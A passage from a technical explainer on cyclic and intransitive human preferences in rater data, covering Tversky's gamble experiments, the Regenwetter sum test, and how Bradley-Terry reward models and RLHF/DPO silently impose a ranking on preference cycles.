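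The human choices split into three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The most common tended to protect children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second most common protected doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. Chawla and colleagues summarize the weights with the exponential of their entropy, which equals 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 3 if three orderings have equal weight. The estimate for the human judgments was 2.57, with a 95% interval of 2.48 to 2.67.

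This shows that one ranking can hide systematic disagreement, but it doesn't establish that pooling people caused it. The model assigns an ordering to each comparison, not to each person, so 59% is a share of comparisons. People with fixed but different values could produce this pattern, and so could people who switch between values from one dilemma to the next.

Several orderings can also appear on purely factual questions. When Chawla and colleagues asked AI models which of two American cities had more people, the answers from four of the seven models required more than one component. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main component ranked Denver 41st, while two others ranked it third. The researchers interpret this as persistent confusion about particular cities. Human raters might make similar factual errors, which would appear in a mixture as groups with different preferences.

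Raheja and Pochhi report a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise data cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. Suppose half the people in one population rank the answers A-B-C and half rank them C-B-A, while in a second population all six rankings are equally common. Both populations split evenly on every pair, so if each person judges only one pair, no amount of data can distinguish them. Asking people to pick the best of the three answers would distinguish the populations, because nobody in the first would choose B, while a third of the second would.

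The mixture model avoids this limit by assuming that every component follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with some choices made at random. In simulations where this assumption held, Chawla and colleagues recovered up to four components well, but their estimates were worse with five. Real choices may not satisfy the assumption. They note that errors correlated across comparisons can look like additional orderings, and that they have no independent check on what the components mean.

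An analyst should therefore check whether the mixture predicts held-out pairs better than a single set of scores does, and whether it reproduces the observed cycles. Chawla and colleagues ran the held-out test on AI models' choices and found that the mixture predicted them at least as well as a single set of scores in most cases.

Rater identifiers allow a more direct test because the analyst can assign each person, instead of each vote, to a component and check whether that person's other choices follow the same ordering. Half the people in the first population above and one sixth in the second prefer both A to B and B to C, so two linked judgments per person would be enough to tell the populations apart. If people's choices keep switching between components, pooling different people does not fully explain the cycles, and the analyst has to look for inconsistency within individuals.

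## Cycles within a single rater

One person can choose A over B, B over C and C over A through carelessness, a change of mind between judgments, or a way of comparing answers that produces the same cycle every time. Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about how to tell these explanations apart. Most of their evidence concerns gambles, but the methods also apply to model answers.

### Tversky's gambles

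In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to create conditions in which a person would repeat the same cycle. He used five gambles whose prizes fell as the chance of winning rose.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

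Each card gave a gamble's prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people comparing neighboring gambles to overlook the 1/24 difference in chance and take the larger prize. The chances for a and e differ by 4/24, which is easy to see, so he expected the same people to choose e over a.

He first tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They then judged all ten pairs 20 times each over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to make their earlier choices harder to remember.

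Six of the eight students had a cycle in their majority choices. The first student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. All the violations went in the direction Tversky had predicted, and he calculated that chance was unlikely to explain those of five students. In an interview afterwards, one student described the rule almost exactly but did not think it could lead to intransitive choices.

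Because Tversky selected his participants, the experiment shows that some people make such choices but not how many do. The result also depends on how closely the options are spaced. Among 36 other students, 13 met the selection criterion with these gambles, but only six did when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning.

A second experiment was closer to judging text. Students compared college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. The instructions said that intellectual ability mattered most but the scores might not be fully reliable. Among the 15 students who passed a similar selection, 31% of triples were intransitive, compared with the 20% expected if their underlying choice rates had fitted a ranking. When one student saw his circular choices, he said he must have made a mistake, but after hearing the rule he called it a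 reasonable way to choose.

### How the same rule applies to model answers

Suppose a rater cares most about accuracy but ignores a difference of one factual error, since she may have miscounted. When accuracy doesn't decide between two answers, she picks the shorter one.

| Answer | Factual errors | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 100 words |
| B | 2 | 200 words |
| C | 1 | 300 words |

A rater might pick A over B and B over C because the one she picks is shorter each time, but C over A because C has two fewer errors. She would make the same choices every time, even with clearer instructions to be careful. Tversky calls this rule a *lexicographic semiorder*. "Lexicographic" means that one attribute, here the number of errors, takes priority, and "semiorder" means that small differences on it don't count.

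A rater can also produce a cycle without ignoring anything. In Tversky's *additive difference model*, a person compares two options attribute by attribute, decides how much each difference counts and adds up the results. Option $x$ beats option $y$ if

$$\sum_i \phi_i\bigl(u_i(x)-u_i(y)\bigr) > 0,$$

where $u_i$ is an option's value on attribute $i$ and $\phi_i$ converts a difference into an advantage or disadvantage. Suppose a gap of one error counts for 1 point and a gap of two errors for 4, while every 100 words saved count for 1.5. A beats B by 1.5 to 1, and B beats C by the same margin. But C beats A by 4 to 3, because the accuracy gap has grown faster than the length gap.

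Tversky proved that with three or more attributes this model guarantees transitive choices only if every $\phi_i$ is a straight line. In that case, adding up the differences is the same as comparing the options' total scores. With two attributes, the two curves must have the same shape apart from a change of units. If the relevant condition fails, a cycle exists among the possible options, though not necessarily among the three a rater sees.

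He also suggested that people are more likely to evaluate each option as a whole when they see options one at a time. If that is true of text, raters who see two answers side by side are more prone to such cycles than raters who judge each answer alone.

### Moving between consistent orders

One person's majority choices can form a cycle even if the person never held a circular preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of an academic adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days. A student proposes two meeting places, and the adviser always picks the nearer one. On any given day, her preferences rank the places by distance. Over many weeks, though, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time.

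Condorcet's paradox can occur within one person, with separate occasions in place of voters. A rater could produce a cycle by thinking mostly about accuracy on one occasion, tone on another and safety on a third.

Regenwetter and his coauthors therefore test a weaker claim than a fixed ranking. They assume that the person has some consistent order in mind at each judgment, although the order may differ from one judgment to the next. For three answers, the test follows from counting how many of these statements are true:

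- A ranks above B.
- B ranks above C.
- C ranks above A.

As explained earlier, a consistent order can make at most two of these true. It also makes at least one true, because if all three were false, they would form the opposite circle. The rate at which the rater chooses A over B is the total probability of the orders that place A above B, and the same goes for the other pairs. The three rates thus add up to the average number of true statements, which must also lie between one and two:

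$$1 \le P(A \text{ over } B)+P(B \text{ over } C)+P(C \text{ over } A) \le 2.$$

The rates in the running example are 70%, 60% and 55%, which add up to 1.85 and are within the limits. One person could produce them by using the 20 raters' four rankings in the same proportions. Three rates of 80% add up to 2.4, which is over the limit, so no mix of rankings can produce them. With three answers, some mix of rankings can produce any rates within the limits. With four or five answers, checking every set of three is enough, but with six or more, the rates must meet further conditions.

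A rater can also fail the sum test without a majority cycle. Regenwetter and his coauthors describe a second adviser who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. The majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which is above the limit of 2. Someone who ranks A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time must rank A above C at least 80% of the time.

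The test has two limits. First, it assumes that the mix of orders is the same for every pair. If a rater's criterion changes from pair to pair, the sum can reach 3, as in the earlier example of three groups of raters, so a failure shows only that no single mix of orders fits all three pairs. Second, errors pull every rate toward 50% and the sum toward 1.5, so a rater with a stable circle of preferences still passes if she errs on at least a third of her judgments.

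The same test applies to votes pooled from many raters, where it is equivalent to the earlier two-thirds limit on the average majority in a cycle of three. Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to 107 pooled datasets from earlier choice experiments. Twelve fell outside the limits, but only four did so significantly, no more than chance would produce at the 5% level. However, pooling can hide individual raters' cycles. If half the raters follow one cycle and half follow its reverse, every rate is 50% and the sum is 1.5, which is within the limits.

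### What reanalyses of the gambles found

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's eight students, six fell outside the limits, but they counted only one as a significant violation. The first student's violation was not significant because his highest sum, 2.15 for gambles a, c and e, was less than one standard error above 2 with 20 judgments per pair. The significant violation was the third student's. He chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time and e over a 75% of the time, for a sum of 2.35, and the test on all his choices together gave p = 0.01.

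They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, and added a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as movie rentals. Each student judged every pair 20 times. One student violated the limits significantly in both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did with the other prizes. Two violations in 54 tests is again about what chance would produce, though both came from the same student. In simulations with rates drawn at random from outside the limits, the test detected 77% of violations. It would detect a smaller share among people whose rates fall just outside the limits, as those of a somewhat careless rater with a stable cycle would.

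The replication also shows that counting one person's circular triads is a poor test of intransitive preference, because the total doesn't show whether the same cycle keeps recurring. One student produced 49 circular triads in 200 triples, almost exactly the one in four expected from coin flips, yet his choice rates fitted a mix of transitive orders perfectly. The student who failed that test of fit produced only 29 with the first set of gambles.

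Later work has strengthened the case that a minority of people have intransitive preferences. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) notes that Tversky's original significance test used the wrong distribution, and that a 1985 correction by Iverson and Falmagne left only one significant majority cycle among the eight students. Using newer methods, Ranyard and colleagues find three.

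They also used *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two models predict the data over all the settings each allows. For three of Tversky's students, the evidence favored unrestricted choice rates over any mix of orders by about ten to one or more. These three include the first student, whose violation was not significant in the earlier test. Ranyard and colleagues report that, across four replications, Bayesian analyses found strong evidence against a mix of orders for about a quarter of participants. That fraction shouldn't be applied to the public, since every experiment used gambles designed to cause cycles and one also screened its participants.

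Later studies have supported Tversky's preferred explanation less than his claim that the cycles exist. Birnbaum (2010) found in three new tests that few people's choices between gambles fitted any lexicographic semiorder. Ranyard and colleagues found that a simplified additive difference model described the choices of five of Tversky's six intransitive students better than a threshold rule did. If raters of model answers have stable cycles, they may be giving disproportionately more weight to large differences than to small ones, rather than ignoring small differences altogether.

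### Unstable judgments of model answers

The evidence on people who judge model answers concerns whether they repeat their own judgments. As noted earlier, Ghafouri and colleagues' *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar pairs. Across all raters, however, it reports conflicts in 136 of 683 such pairs, or 20%. Both figures can be right only if raters with few similar pairs conflicted far more often than those with many, so the median is probably based on a few judgments per person.

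Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same model's identical answers to the same prompt. One rater scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real opinion and that 14 others reflected preferences formed on the spot. They chose these cases because the scores conflicted, so the cases don't show how often raters contradict themselves.

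They also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. For prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts, because more consistent raters tended to rate prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average.

Removing those raters may not make the labels more accurate. Someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favor such raters over careful ones. A developer could compare the 18.6% with the share of labels that would change after removing the same number of raters at random. Ghafouri and colleagues say the effect of such filtering on reward models is an open question.

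Such results measure instability, not cycles. A rater who scores every answer 30 points lower on Tuesday than on Monday is unstable but ranks them the same way both days.

Similar prompts may also deserve different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues matched prompts by the similarity of their *embeddings*, numerical summaries of a text's meaning, but two prompts with similar embeddings can differ in one word that changes the right answer. The researchers judged that four of the seven PluriHarms pairs differed meaningfully in harm, and they scored those pairs by whether raters got the direction of the difference right. This problem doesn't affect the 44 identical cases in PRISM. However, PRISM raters saw up to four answers together at the start of a conversation, so the same answer might score higher beside poor alternatives than beside good ones.

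### Uneven attention

A rater may have one stable ranking and still produce choices that no set of scores fits, because some differences are easier to notice than others. Xing, whose measurement of Arena votes appeared earlier, models the log-odds of choosing one answer over another as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in quality the rater would see after careful thought, and $\beta \ge 0$ is the attention the rater gives the comparison. The *default* $\eta$ covers influences unrelated to that difference, such as answer order or formatting.

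If attention is the same for every pair and there is no default, $\beta$ only rescales the scores and the Bradley-Terry model still fits. If attention varies, additivity usually fails. Suppose A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0, and C's flaws are obvious next to B but hard to notice next to A, perhaps because A and C discuss different facts. The attention values below come from one of Xing's examples. The last column adds a default of 0.8 in favor of C whenever it appears, for example because it has neat headings.

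| Pair | Quality gap | Attention | Win rate, no default | Win rate, default favoring C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 77% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 40% |

Without the default, every majority favors the better answer. Additivity still fails, because the first two rows imply that A should beat C 92% of the time. As long as $\beta$ is not negative, uneven attention alone can weaken a preference but never reverse it, so the majorities always follow the true ranking.

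The default produces the cycle. The rater sees C's flaws when she compares it with B, so C loses despite its headings. She misses those flaws when she compares C with A, so the headings decide the comparison in C's favor. The result is a majority for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. The headings help C equally in both comparisons, so scores could have accounted for their effect if she had been equally attentive throughout.

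These rates also pass the sum test (0.60 + 0.77 + 0.60 = 1.97), so the test would not distinguish this rater from one who switches between orders. Xing proves more generally that if the defaults are unknown, any set of true qualities can be made to fit any set of choice rates. More votes of the same kind cannot show whether a split near 50% means two answers are equally good or raters missed a large difference.

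#### What response times add

Xing suggests recording how long each choice takes and tests the idea on an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars. They had to pick the bar closer to a target angle, so the researchers knew exactly how much closer one bar was than the other. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

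A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. Identifying one of the four possible sizes takes up to two bits, so an analyst would have to average many response times to learn much about one pair.

Participants also varied in attention or skill. The same difference between bars had six times as large an effect on the choices of the most sensitive participant as on those of the least sensitive. The log-odds of choosing a bar were 0.91 higher when participants looked at it for a second longer than the other, nearly as large an increase as for one step of real difference. Xing notes that people may look longer at the bar they are about to choose.

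Response times are harder to interpret for text than for bars, because reading time depends on the length of an answer, and a rater who misses a factual error may choose quickly and confidently, as if the difference were large. The bar experiment had no important but hidden differences, so it doesn't test whether response times can reveal them. A more direct check is to point out the error and ask the rater to judge again. If the choice changes, the rater had probably missed the error.

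### A test for individual raters

Having 20 raters judge each pair twice, as proposed earlier, can show that some raters contradict themselves but not why. To find out why, a developer needs many judgments from each rater on the same three answers.

1. **Repeat each pair about 20 times.** Spread the repeats over several weeks, again mixed with other prompts. Regenwetter and colleagues never showed a pair again within five trials of the same set. Text is easier to remember than a disc, and a rater who recalls and repeats one careless choice will appear to have a stable cycle.
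2. **Randomize the order of the pairs and the side on which each answer appears.** If A is always on the left against B, B against C, and C against A, someone who always picks the left answer produces a perfect circle.
3. **Allow ties.** Forced choices can create cycles, as explained earlier. With ties, the lower limit of the sum test no longer holds, so the analyst should add up the strict choices in each direction around the circle and check that neither sum exceeds 2.
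4. **Record the rater, the session, the time taken and the main reason for each choice.** Include a few pairs with one clearly better answer to identify raters who aren't paying attention.
5. **Analyze each rater separately.** Pool the results only after checking that individual cycles don't cancel out.

The three explanations then lead to different patterns, although they overlap.

| Explanation | Majorities over the repeats | Sum of the three rates | Reason given for one pair |
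|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors around one ranking | Fit a ranking | Between 1 and 2 | Mostly stable |
| Changing criteria | Ranking or cycle | Between 1 and 2 | Changes between repeats |
| Stable intransitivity | Cycle | Above 2 if errors are rare | Stable, but may differ between pairs |

The last column is useful when the sum is inconclusive. The rater in the errors-and-length example always cites length for A against B and accuracy for C against A, whereas a rater with changing criteria sometimes cites accuracy and sometimes length for the same pair. Raters may invent reasons after choosing, so this evidence should only supplement the choice data.

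Comparing judgments within a session also helps. Imagine three raters who all choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time. The first adopts a new ranking for each session, the second adopts a new one for each judgment, and the third has a stable circular preference but errs in a third of judgments. If one judgment on each pair is taken from the same session, the first rater never produces a circular triad, while the other two do so a third of the time. Choice rates alone can't separate any of the three. To separate the last two, the developer can give raters more time so that they make fewer errors. The sum of the three choice rates should then rise above 2 for the rater with the stable circular preference, but stay at 2 or below for the rater who keeps switching rankings.

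Twenty repeats of each pair are enough to detect only strong cycles. If a rater makes each of the three choices in a cycle 80% of the time, a one-sided test at the 5% level has roughly an 80% chance of detecting the cycle. Detecting a cycle whose three rates sum to 2.15, as they did for Tversky's first student, would take about 160 repeats of each pair, more than most raters would tolerate. Even 20 repeats of three pairs require 60 judgments per rater on a single prompt, so the test suits only a few carefully chosen prompts.

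When many raters take the test, up to one in 20 will fail by chance even if all of them switch between consistent orders. The developer can retest those who fail on the same answers and count only the new judgments. If a rater's choices form the same cycle again, with a sum clearly above 2, that is much better evidence of stable intransitivity than many circular triads collected once.

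## What a scalar reward model does with a cycle

A scalar reward model is trained on a list of choices between pairs of answers. A cycle looks the same in that list whether it comes from pooling raters who are each consistent or from one person with a stable circular preference. The model must give each answer a number, and numbers always have an order, so training turns every cycle into a ranking. *Silent tie-breaking* is the ordering that a scalar model imposes on a cycle when no one chose the rule for it.

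### Which majorities a score can represent

No set of scores can match the 20 raters' majorities. A beats B and B beats C, so A's score would have to be higher than B's, and B's higher than C's. That would put A's score above C's, but C beats A, so C's score would also have to be higher than A's. Scores can't match a longer cycle either, because they would have to fall at every step and still return to the starting value.

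Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if no pair is tied, some score agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. One way to find such a score is to start from any answer, move to one that beats it, and keep going. Without a cycle, this path never returns to an earlier answer, so it ends at an answer that beats all the others. That answer gets the highest score. Removing it and repeating the search gives the next-highest score, and so on until every answer has one.

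This theorem requires only that the majority's choice have the higher score, by any margin, so it applies to every rule under which a higher score means a better chance of winning.

The Bradley-Terry model has a stricter condition because the gap between two answers' scores must equal the log-odds. Xing shows that scores can reproduce the log-odds exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of compared pairs. Log-odds that come from scores always cancel around a loop, as the Hodge decomposition showed. Conversely, if every loop adds up to zero, an analyst can set one answer's score to zero and find any other answer's score by adding the log-odds along a path to it, because all paths give the same total. The 20 raters' log-odds add up to 1.45, so they fail this condition.

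Data that meet the loop condition may still produce misleading scores. If raters favor a familiar format by the same amount in every comparison, the effect cancels out around each loop, and the scores include it as if it were part of the response's quality.

### What training does instead

Developers usually fit the Bradley-Terry model without checking the loop condition. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that it is then unclear whether the fitted model recovers the preferences in the data.

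If each answer has its own score, training looks for the scores that maximize

$$\sum_i w_i r_i-\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\ln\left(e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}\right),$$

where $w_i$ is the number of comparisons that answer $i$ wins and $n_{ij}$ is the number between $i$ and $j$. At the maximum, the model predicts the right total number of wins for every answer, though it may get individual pairs wrong.

No formula gives the scores directly, but repeating a simple update finds them. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) uses this method to rank research proposals. With $s_i=e^{r_i}$, each step replaces $s_i$ with

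$$\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}/(s_i+s_j)}.$$

Among the 20 raters, A wins 23 of its 40 comparisons, C wins 19 and B wins 18. If every $s$ starts at 1, the first update gives 1.15 for A, 0.95 for C and 0.90 for B. With further updates, and rescaling to a sum of three each time, the values converge to 1.21, 0.93 and 0.86. Taking logarithms and centering them on zero gives scores of 0.20 for A, −0.07 for C and −0.13 for B.

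| Pair | Actual win rate | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 58.3% |
| B over C | 60% | 48.3% |
| C over A | 55% | 43.3% |

Each prediction is 11.7 percentage points too low. The model predicts too few wins for A against B, so to get A's total right it must predict too many against C by the same amount. The same reasoning applies to B and C, so all three errors are the same size.

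The resulting order (A, C, B) contradicts two of the three majorities. The order A, B, C would have contradicted only the narrowest one, the 11-to-9 preference for C over A.

When all the win rates are close to 50%, Xing shows that the fit is approximately a weighted version of the Hodge decomposition described earlier. It keeps the part of the log-odds that scores can produce and discards the cyclic component. The cost, in nats per comparison, is about

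$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_e \rho_e c_e^2,$$

where $\rho_e$ is the share of comparisons on pair $e$ and $c_e$ is that pair's cyclic component. The factor of one-eighth comes from the shape of the loss near even odds, where an error of $c$ in the log-odds costs about $c^2/8$.

The approximation works reasonably well for the 20 raters, even though a 70% win rate is some way from 50%. Each pair has a cyclic component of 0.48, so the predicted loss is 0.029 nats, or 0.042 bits, and the actual loss is 0.040 bits. For the Arena votes, Xing found that the approximation came within about ten percent of the measured loss.

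A scalar reward model fits a cycle worst when the cycle is perfect. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, with equal numbers of comparisons, no Bradley-Terry scores can fit the data better than a coin flip. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) proves this for cycles of any length. The model gives A a probability of $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$ of beating B, which is never more than $\tfrac12\sqrt{s_A/s_B}$. The square roots cancel when the bounds for the three pairs are multiplied, so the model's probability of getting all three results right is at most 1/8, the same as guessing each by coin flip. The best fit gives all three answers the same score.

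### Ordering by average win rate

When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate. Xiao and colleagues give a short proof. The fit makes each answer's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, and answers with higher scores have higher predicted averages because a higher score raises the predicted win rate against every opponent.

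This matches the ordering from the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an answer one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. For the 20 raters, that order is A, C, B.

Under this rule, the order of two answers can depend on which other answers are compared. If raters had seen only A and C, C would score higher, because 11 of 20 prefer it. Adding B puts A ahead, because A beats B by a wider margin than C loses to B.

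Near-copies can have a similar effect. Suppose the language model generated three almost identical versions of C, and raters split evenly between any two of them. The average win rates would be 52.5% for B, 51.3% for A and 48.8% for each version of C. B would now come first, although no rater's opinion had changed and every pair still had the same number of comparisons.

### How the sampling plan changes the winner

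Comparing some pairs of answers more often than others can change the order of the scores, even when the answers and the raters' preferences stay the same. The table shows the best-fitting scores for the 20 raters' win rates under five sampling plans.

| Share of comparisons on A–B, B–C, C–A | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.20 | −0.13 | −0.07 | A, C, B |
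| 10%, 45%, 45% | −0.05 | 0.12 | −0.07 | B, A, C |
| 0%, 50%, 50% | −0.27 | 0.34 | −0.07 | B, C, A |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 0.22 | −0.63 | 0.42 | C, A, B |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.70 | −0.15 | −0.55 | A, B, C |

In the second row, most of A's and B's comparisons are against C. B wins 60% of those and A wins 45%, so B ranks first, despite losing to A by 14 votes to 6. The fit misorders the pair with the fewest comparisons because errors there add the least to the loss. B overtakes A once the A–B pair makes up less than about 16% of the comparisons, assuming the other two pairs share the rest equally.

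In the last three rows, raters never compare one of the pairs. The remaining two pairs form a chain, which scores can fit perfectly, and a different answer ranks first in each row. The fit doesn't show that the missing comparison would have completed a cycle.

A developer could end up with any of these plans by accident. The earlier filter, which keeps only pairs with at least 60% agreement, removes C's majority over A and so produces the last row. Collecting extra votes on closely matched pairs would also make the shares unequal.

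### A wrong winner without a cycle

Liu, Long and colleagues proved that a suitable score exists when there is no cycle, but Bradley-Terry training may not find it. In Xing's example of uneven attention, the true order is A, then B, then C, and every majority agrees with it. A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% and B beats C 88%. But if each pair is sampled equally, the best-fitting scores are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B comes first because its large margin over C gives it an average win rate of 64%, compared with 60% for A. More votes in the same proportions would make the score estimates more precise without correcting the order.

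This can happen even without uneven attention. In an example from Liu, Long and colleagues, two raters rank three answers A, B, C and three raters rank them C, A, B. Three of the five raters put C first, so it beats both A and B by 3 to 2. But A beats B by 5 to 0, which gives A an average win rate of 70% to C's 60%, so the reward model ranks A first.

### Other silent tie-breakers

*Regularization* discourages extreme scores, often by subtracting a penalty based on their squares. It can change the order of the answers. Suppose the B–C pair gets 5% of the comparisons and the other two pairs get 47.5% each. Without regularization, the 20 raters' win rates produce the order C, A, B. A strong penalty makes the scores roughly proportional to each answer's wins minus its losses, and the order becomes A, C, B.

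A neural reward model also shares features across prompts instead of learning a separate score for each answer, so patterns in other prompts can affect how it ranks the answers in a cycle. If raters usually preferred longer answers on other prompts, the model may rank the longest of the three first. Xiao and colleagues cite a proof by Ge and colleagues that reward models linear in their features can fail to reproduce majority preferences, even when those preferences are transitive and every pair is compared equally often. Such models can even give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers.

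The random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data, may also affect how the model ranks the answers in a cycle. If each answer has its own score and the comparisons are connected, the seed makes no difference once training has converged, because there is a single best solution. A neural network isn't guaranteed to reach the same solution from every seed, and ranking a cycle differently from the best fit barely increases the loss. For the 20 raters, giving A and C equal scores increases it by only about 0.006 bits per comparison, so a small difference between training runs could reverse the two. A developer can check for this by training several reward models with different seeds and comparing their rankings on prompts known to contain cycles.

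### Why training loss and held-out accuracy miss the problem

The training loss depends on the votes only through each answer's total wins and the number of comparisons on each pair. Two datasets that match on both therefore give the same scores and the same loss, even if only one contains a cycle.

| Pair | The 20 raters | Another possible set of votes |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 14–6 | 11–9 |
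| B against C | 12–8 | 9–11 |
| C against A | 11–9 | 8–12 |

In both columns, A wins 23 comparisons, C wins 19 and B wins 18. The votes in the last column fit the ranking A, C, B, while the 20 raters' votes form a cycle. The training loss is 0.989 bits per comparison in each case, barely better than the one bit of a coin flip. A developer can't tell from this loss whether the raters have a weak shared preference or strong preferences that cancel out because they form a cycle.

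Held-out accuracy, the share of unseen votes that the model predicts correctly, does differ between the two columns. The order A, C, B agrees with 57% of the votes in the last column and 52% of the 20 raters' votes. But developers usually look at the average over a whole dataset. If 5% of prompts had cycles like this one, a five-point difference on those prompts would change the average by a quarter of a point, which ordinary disagreement between raters would easily hide.

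Held-out votes usually come from the same sampling plan as the training votes, so held-out accuracy can also favor an order that results from that plan. When the A–B pair gets 10% of the comparisons, the fitted order B, A, C correctly predicts 50.3% of new votes sampled in the same way, while the order fitted under equal sampling, A, C, B, predicts only 45.3%. This test would therefore favor the order that puts B above A, although 70% of raters prefer A to B.

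A more useful check compares predicted and actual win rates pair by pair. If the model underpredicts all three win rates in the same direction around a triangle (A over B, B over C, and C over A), it is discarding a cyclic component. The tests described earlier can then show whether that component is larger than expected by chance.

### From scores to a trained language model

Reinforcement learning magnifies the effect of small score differences. The usual objective rewards the language model for high-scoring answers and subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, normally the model as it was before this stage. Raheja and Pochhi give the solution. If the reference model produces answer $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the trained model produces it with probability

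$$\pi(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model produces A, B and C equally often, and the scores are those from equal sampling.

| Penalty strength $\tau$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 29% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 3% | 6% |
| 0.02 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

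With a weak penalty, the model nearly always answers A, although 11 of the 20 raters prefer C. As the penalty approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring answer approaches one. This collapse would also happen without a cycle, even if only 51% of raters preferred the winner. But with a cycle, a majority prefers another answer to the winner, and which answer wins may depend on the sampling plan.

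Chance can have an equally large effect. In a symmetric cycle of three answers where each beats the next by 14 votes to 6, all three scores are equal, so the trained model keeps the reference model's probabilities. If one of the 60 votes switches from B to A, making that pair 15 to 5, A's score rises to only 0.07. But with $\tau=0.02$, that is enough for the trained model to produce A 96% of the time.

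A stronger penalty reduces the collapse by keeping the model closer to the reference model. The result then depends more on how often the reference model already produced each response, so it is no more faithful to the raters. If the reference model produced A 10% of the time and B and C 45% each, training on the same scores would raise A's share to 68% with $\tau=0.1$, but to 13% with $\tau=1$.

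Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the same assumption about preferences. Rearranging the formula above gives

$$r(y)=\tau\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\tau\ln Z.$$

DPO replaces the score in the Bradley-Terry loss with this expression. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the loss compares two answers. If the language model is flexible enough to reach the best solution, DPO trained on the 20 raters' votes gives exactly the probabilities in the table. Unequal sampling and missing pairs also affect DPO as they affect a scalar reward model.

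### When standard training finds the Condorcet winner

Xiao and colleagues defend standard training. They assume that exactly one rater judges each pair of answers to a prompt, though different raters may judge different pairs and the choices may be circular. Under this assumption, they prove that the reward model scores the Condorcet winner highest if there is one, and that it reproduces the complete ranking if the recorded choices fit one.

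The proof follows from the Borda result. With one vote per pair, an answer's average win rate is the share of its rivals it beats. A Condorcet winner beats all of them and every other answer loses at least once, so the Condorcet winner has the highest average win rate. Large margins can't distort the order because every recorded margin is one vote to none.

This defence has limits in practice. The condition requires a vote on every pair, which rules out datasets where raters only pick the best of several answers. InstructGPT's rankings do supply every pair, but a single contractor's ranking can't contain a cycle anyway. The theorem also assumes that scores can take any value for each prompt, whereas a neural reward model shares features across prompts.

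The best-fitting scores aren't finite in the cases the theorem covers. If an answer wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so the score grows until regularization or the end of training stops it. A penalty on squared scores keeps them finite and preserves the order when every pair has one vote. Stopping a neural network's training early doesn't guarantee that the order is preserved.

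The theorem's most serious limit is that it concerns the winner of the recorded votes, which may not be the population's winner. In Xing's example, A is the population's Condorcet winner, but if one randomly chosen rater judges each pair, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its own 35% of the time. The reward model would correctly identify the recorded winner in each case, but that winner would be B almost as often as A. If similar answers appeared on many prompts and the model learned a common pattern from them, it would in effect pool the votes. B's large margin over C would then count again, and B could come first overall.

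Xiao and colleagues describe the favorable result as largely incidental, because it depends on developers collecting only one vote per pair to save money. They recommend caution when several raters judge each pair, and propose replacing those raters' votes with a single majority label, which is one of several explicit rules a developer could adopt.

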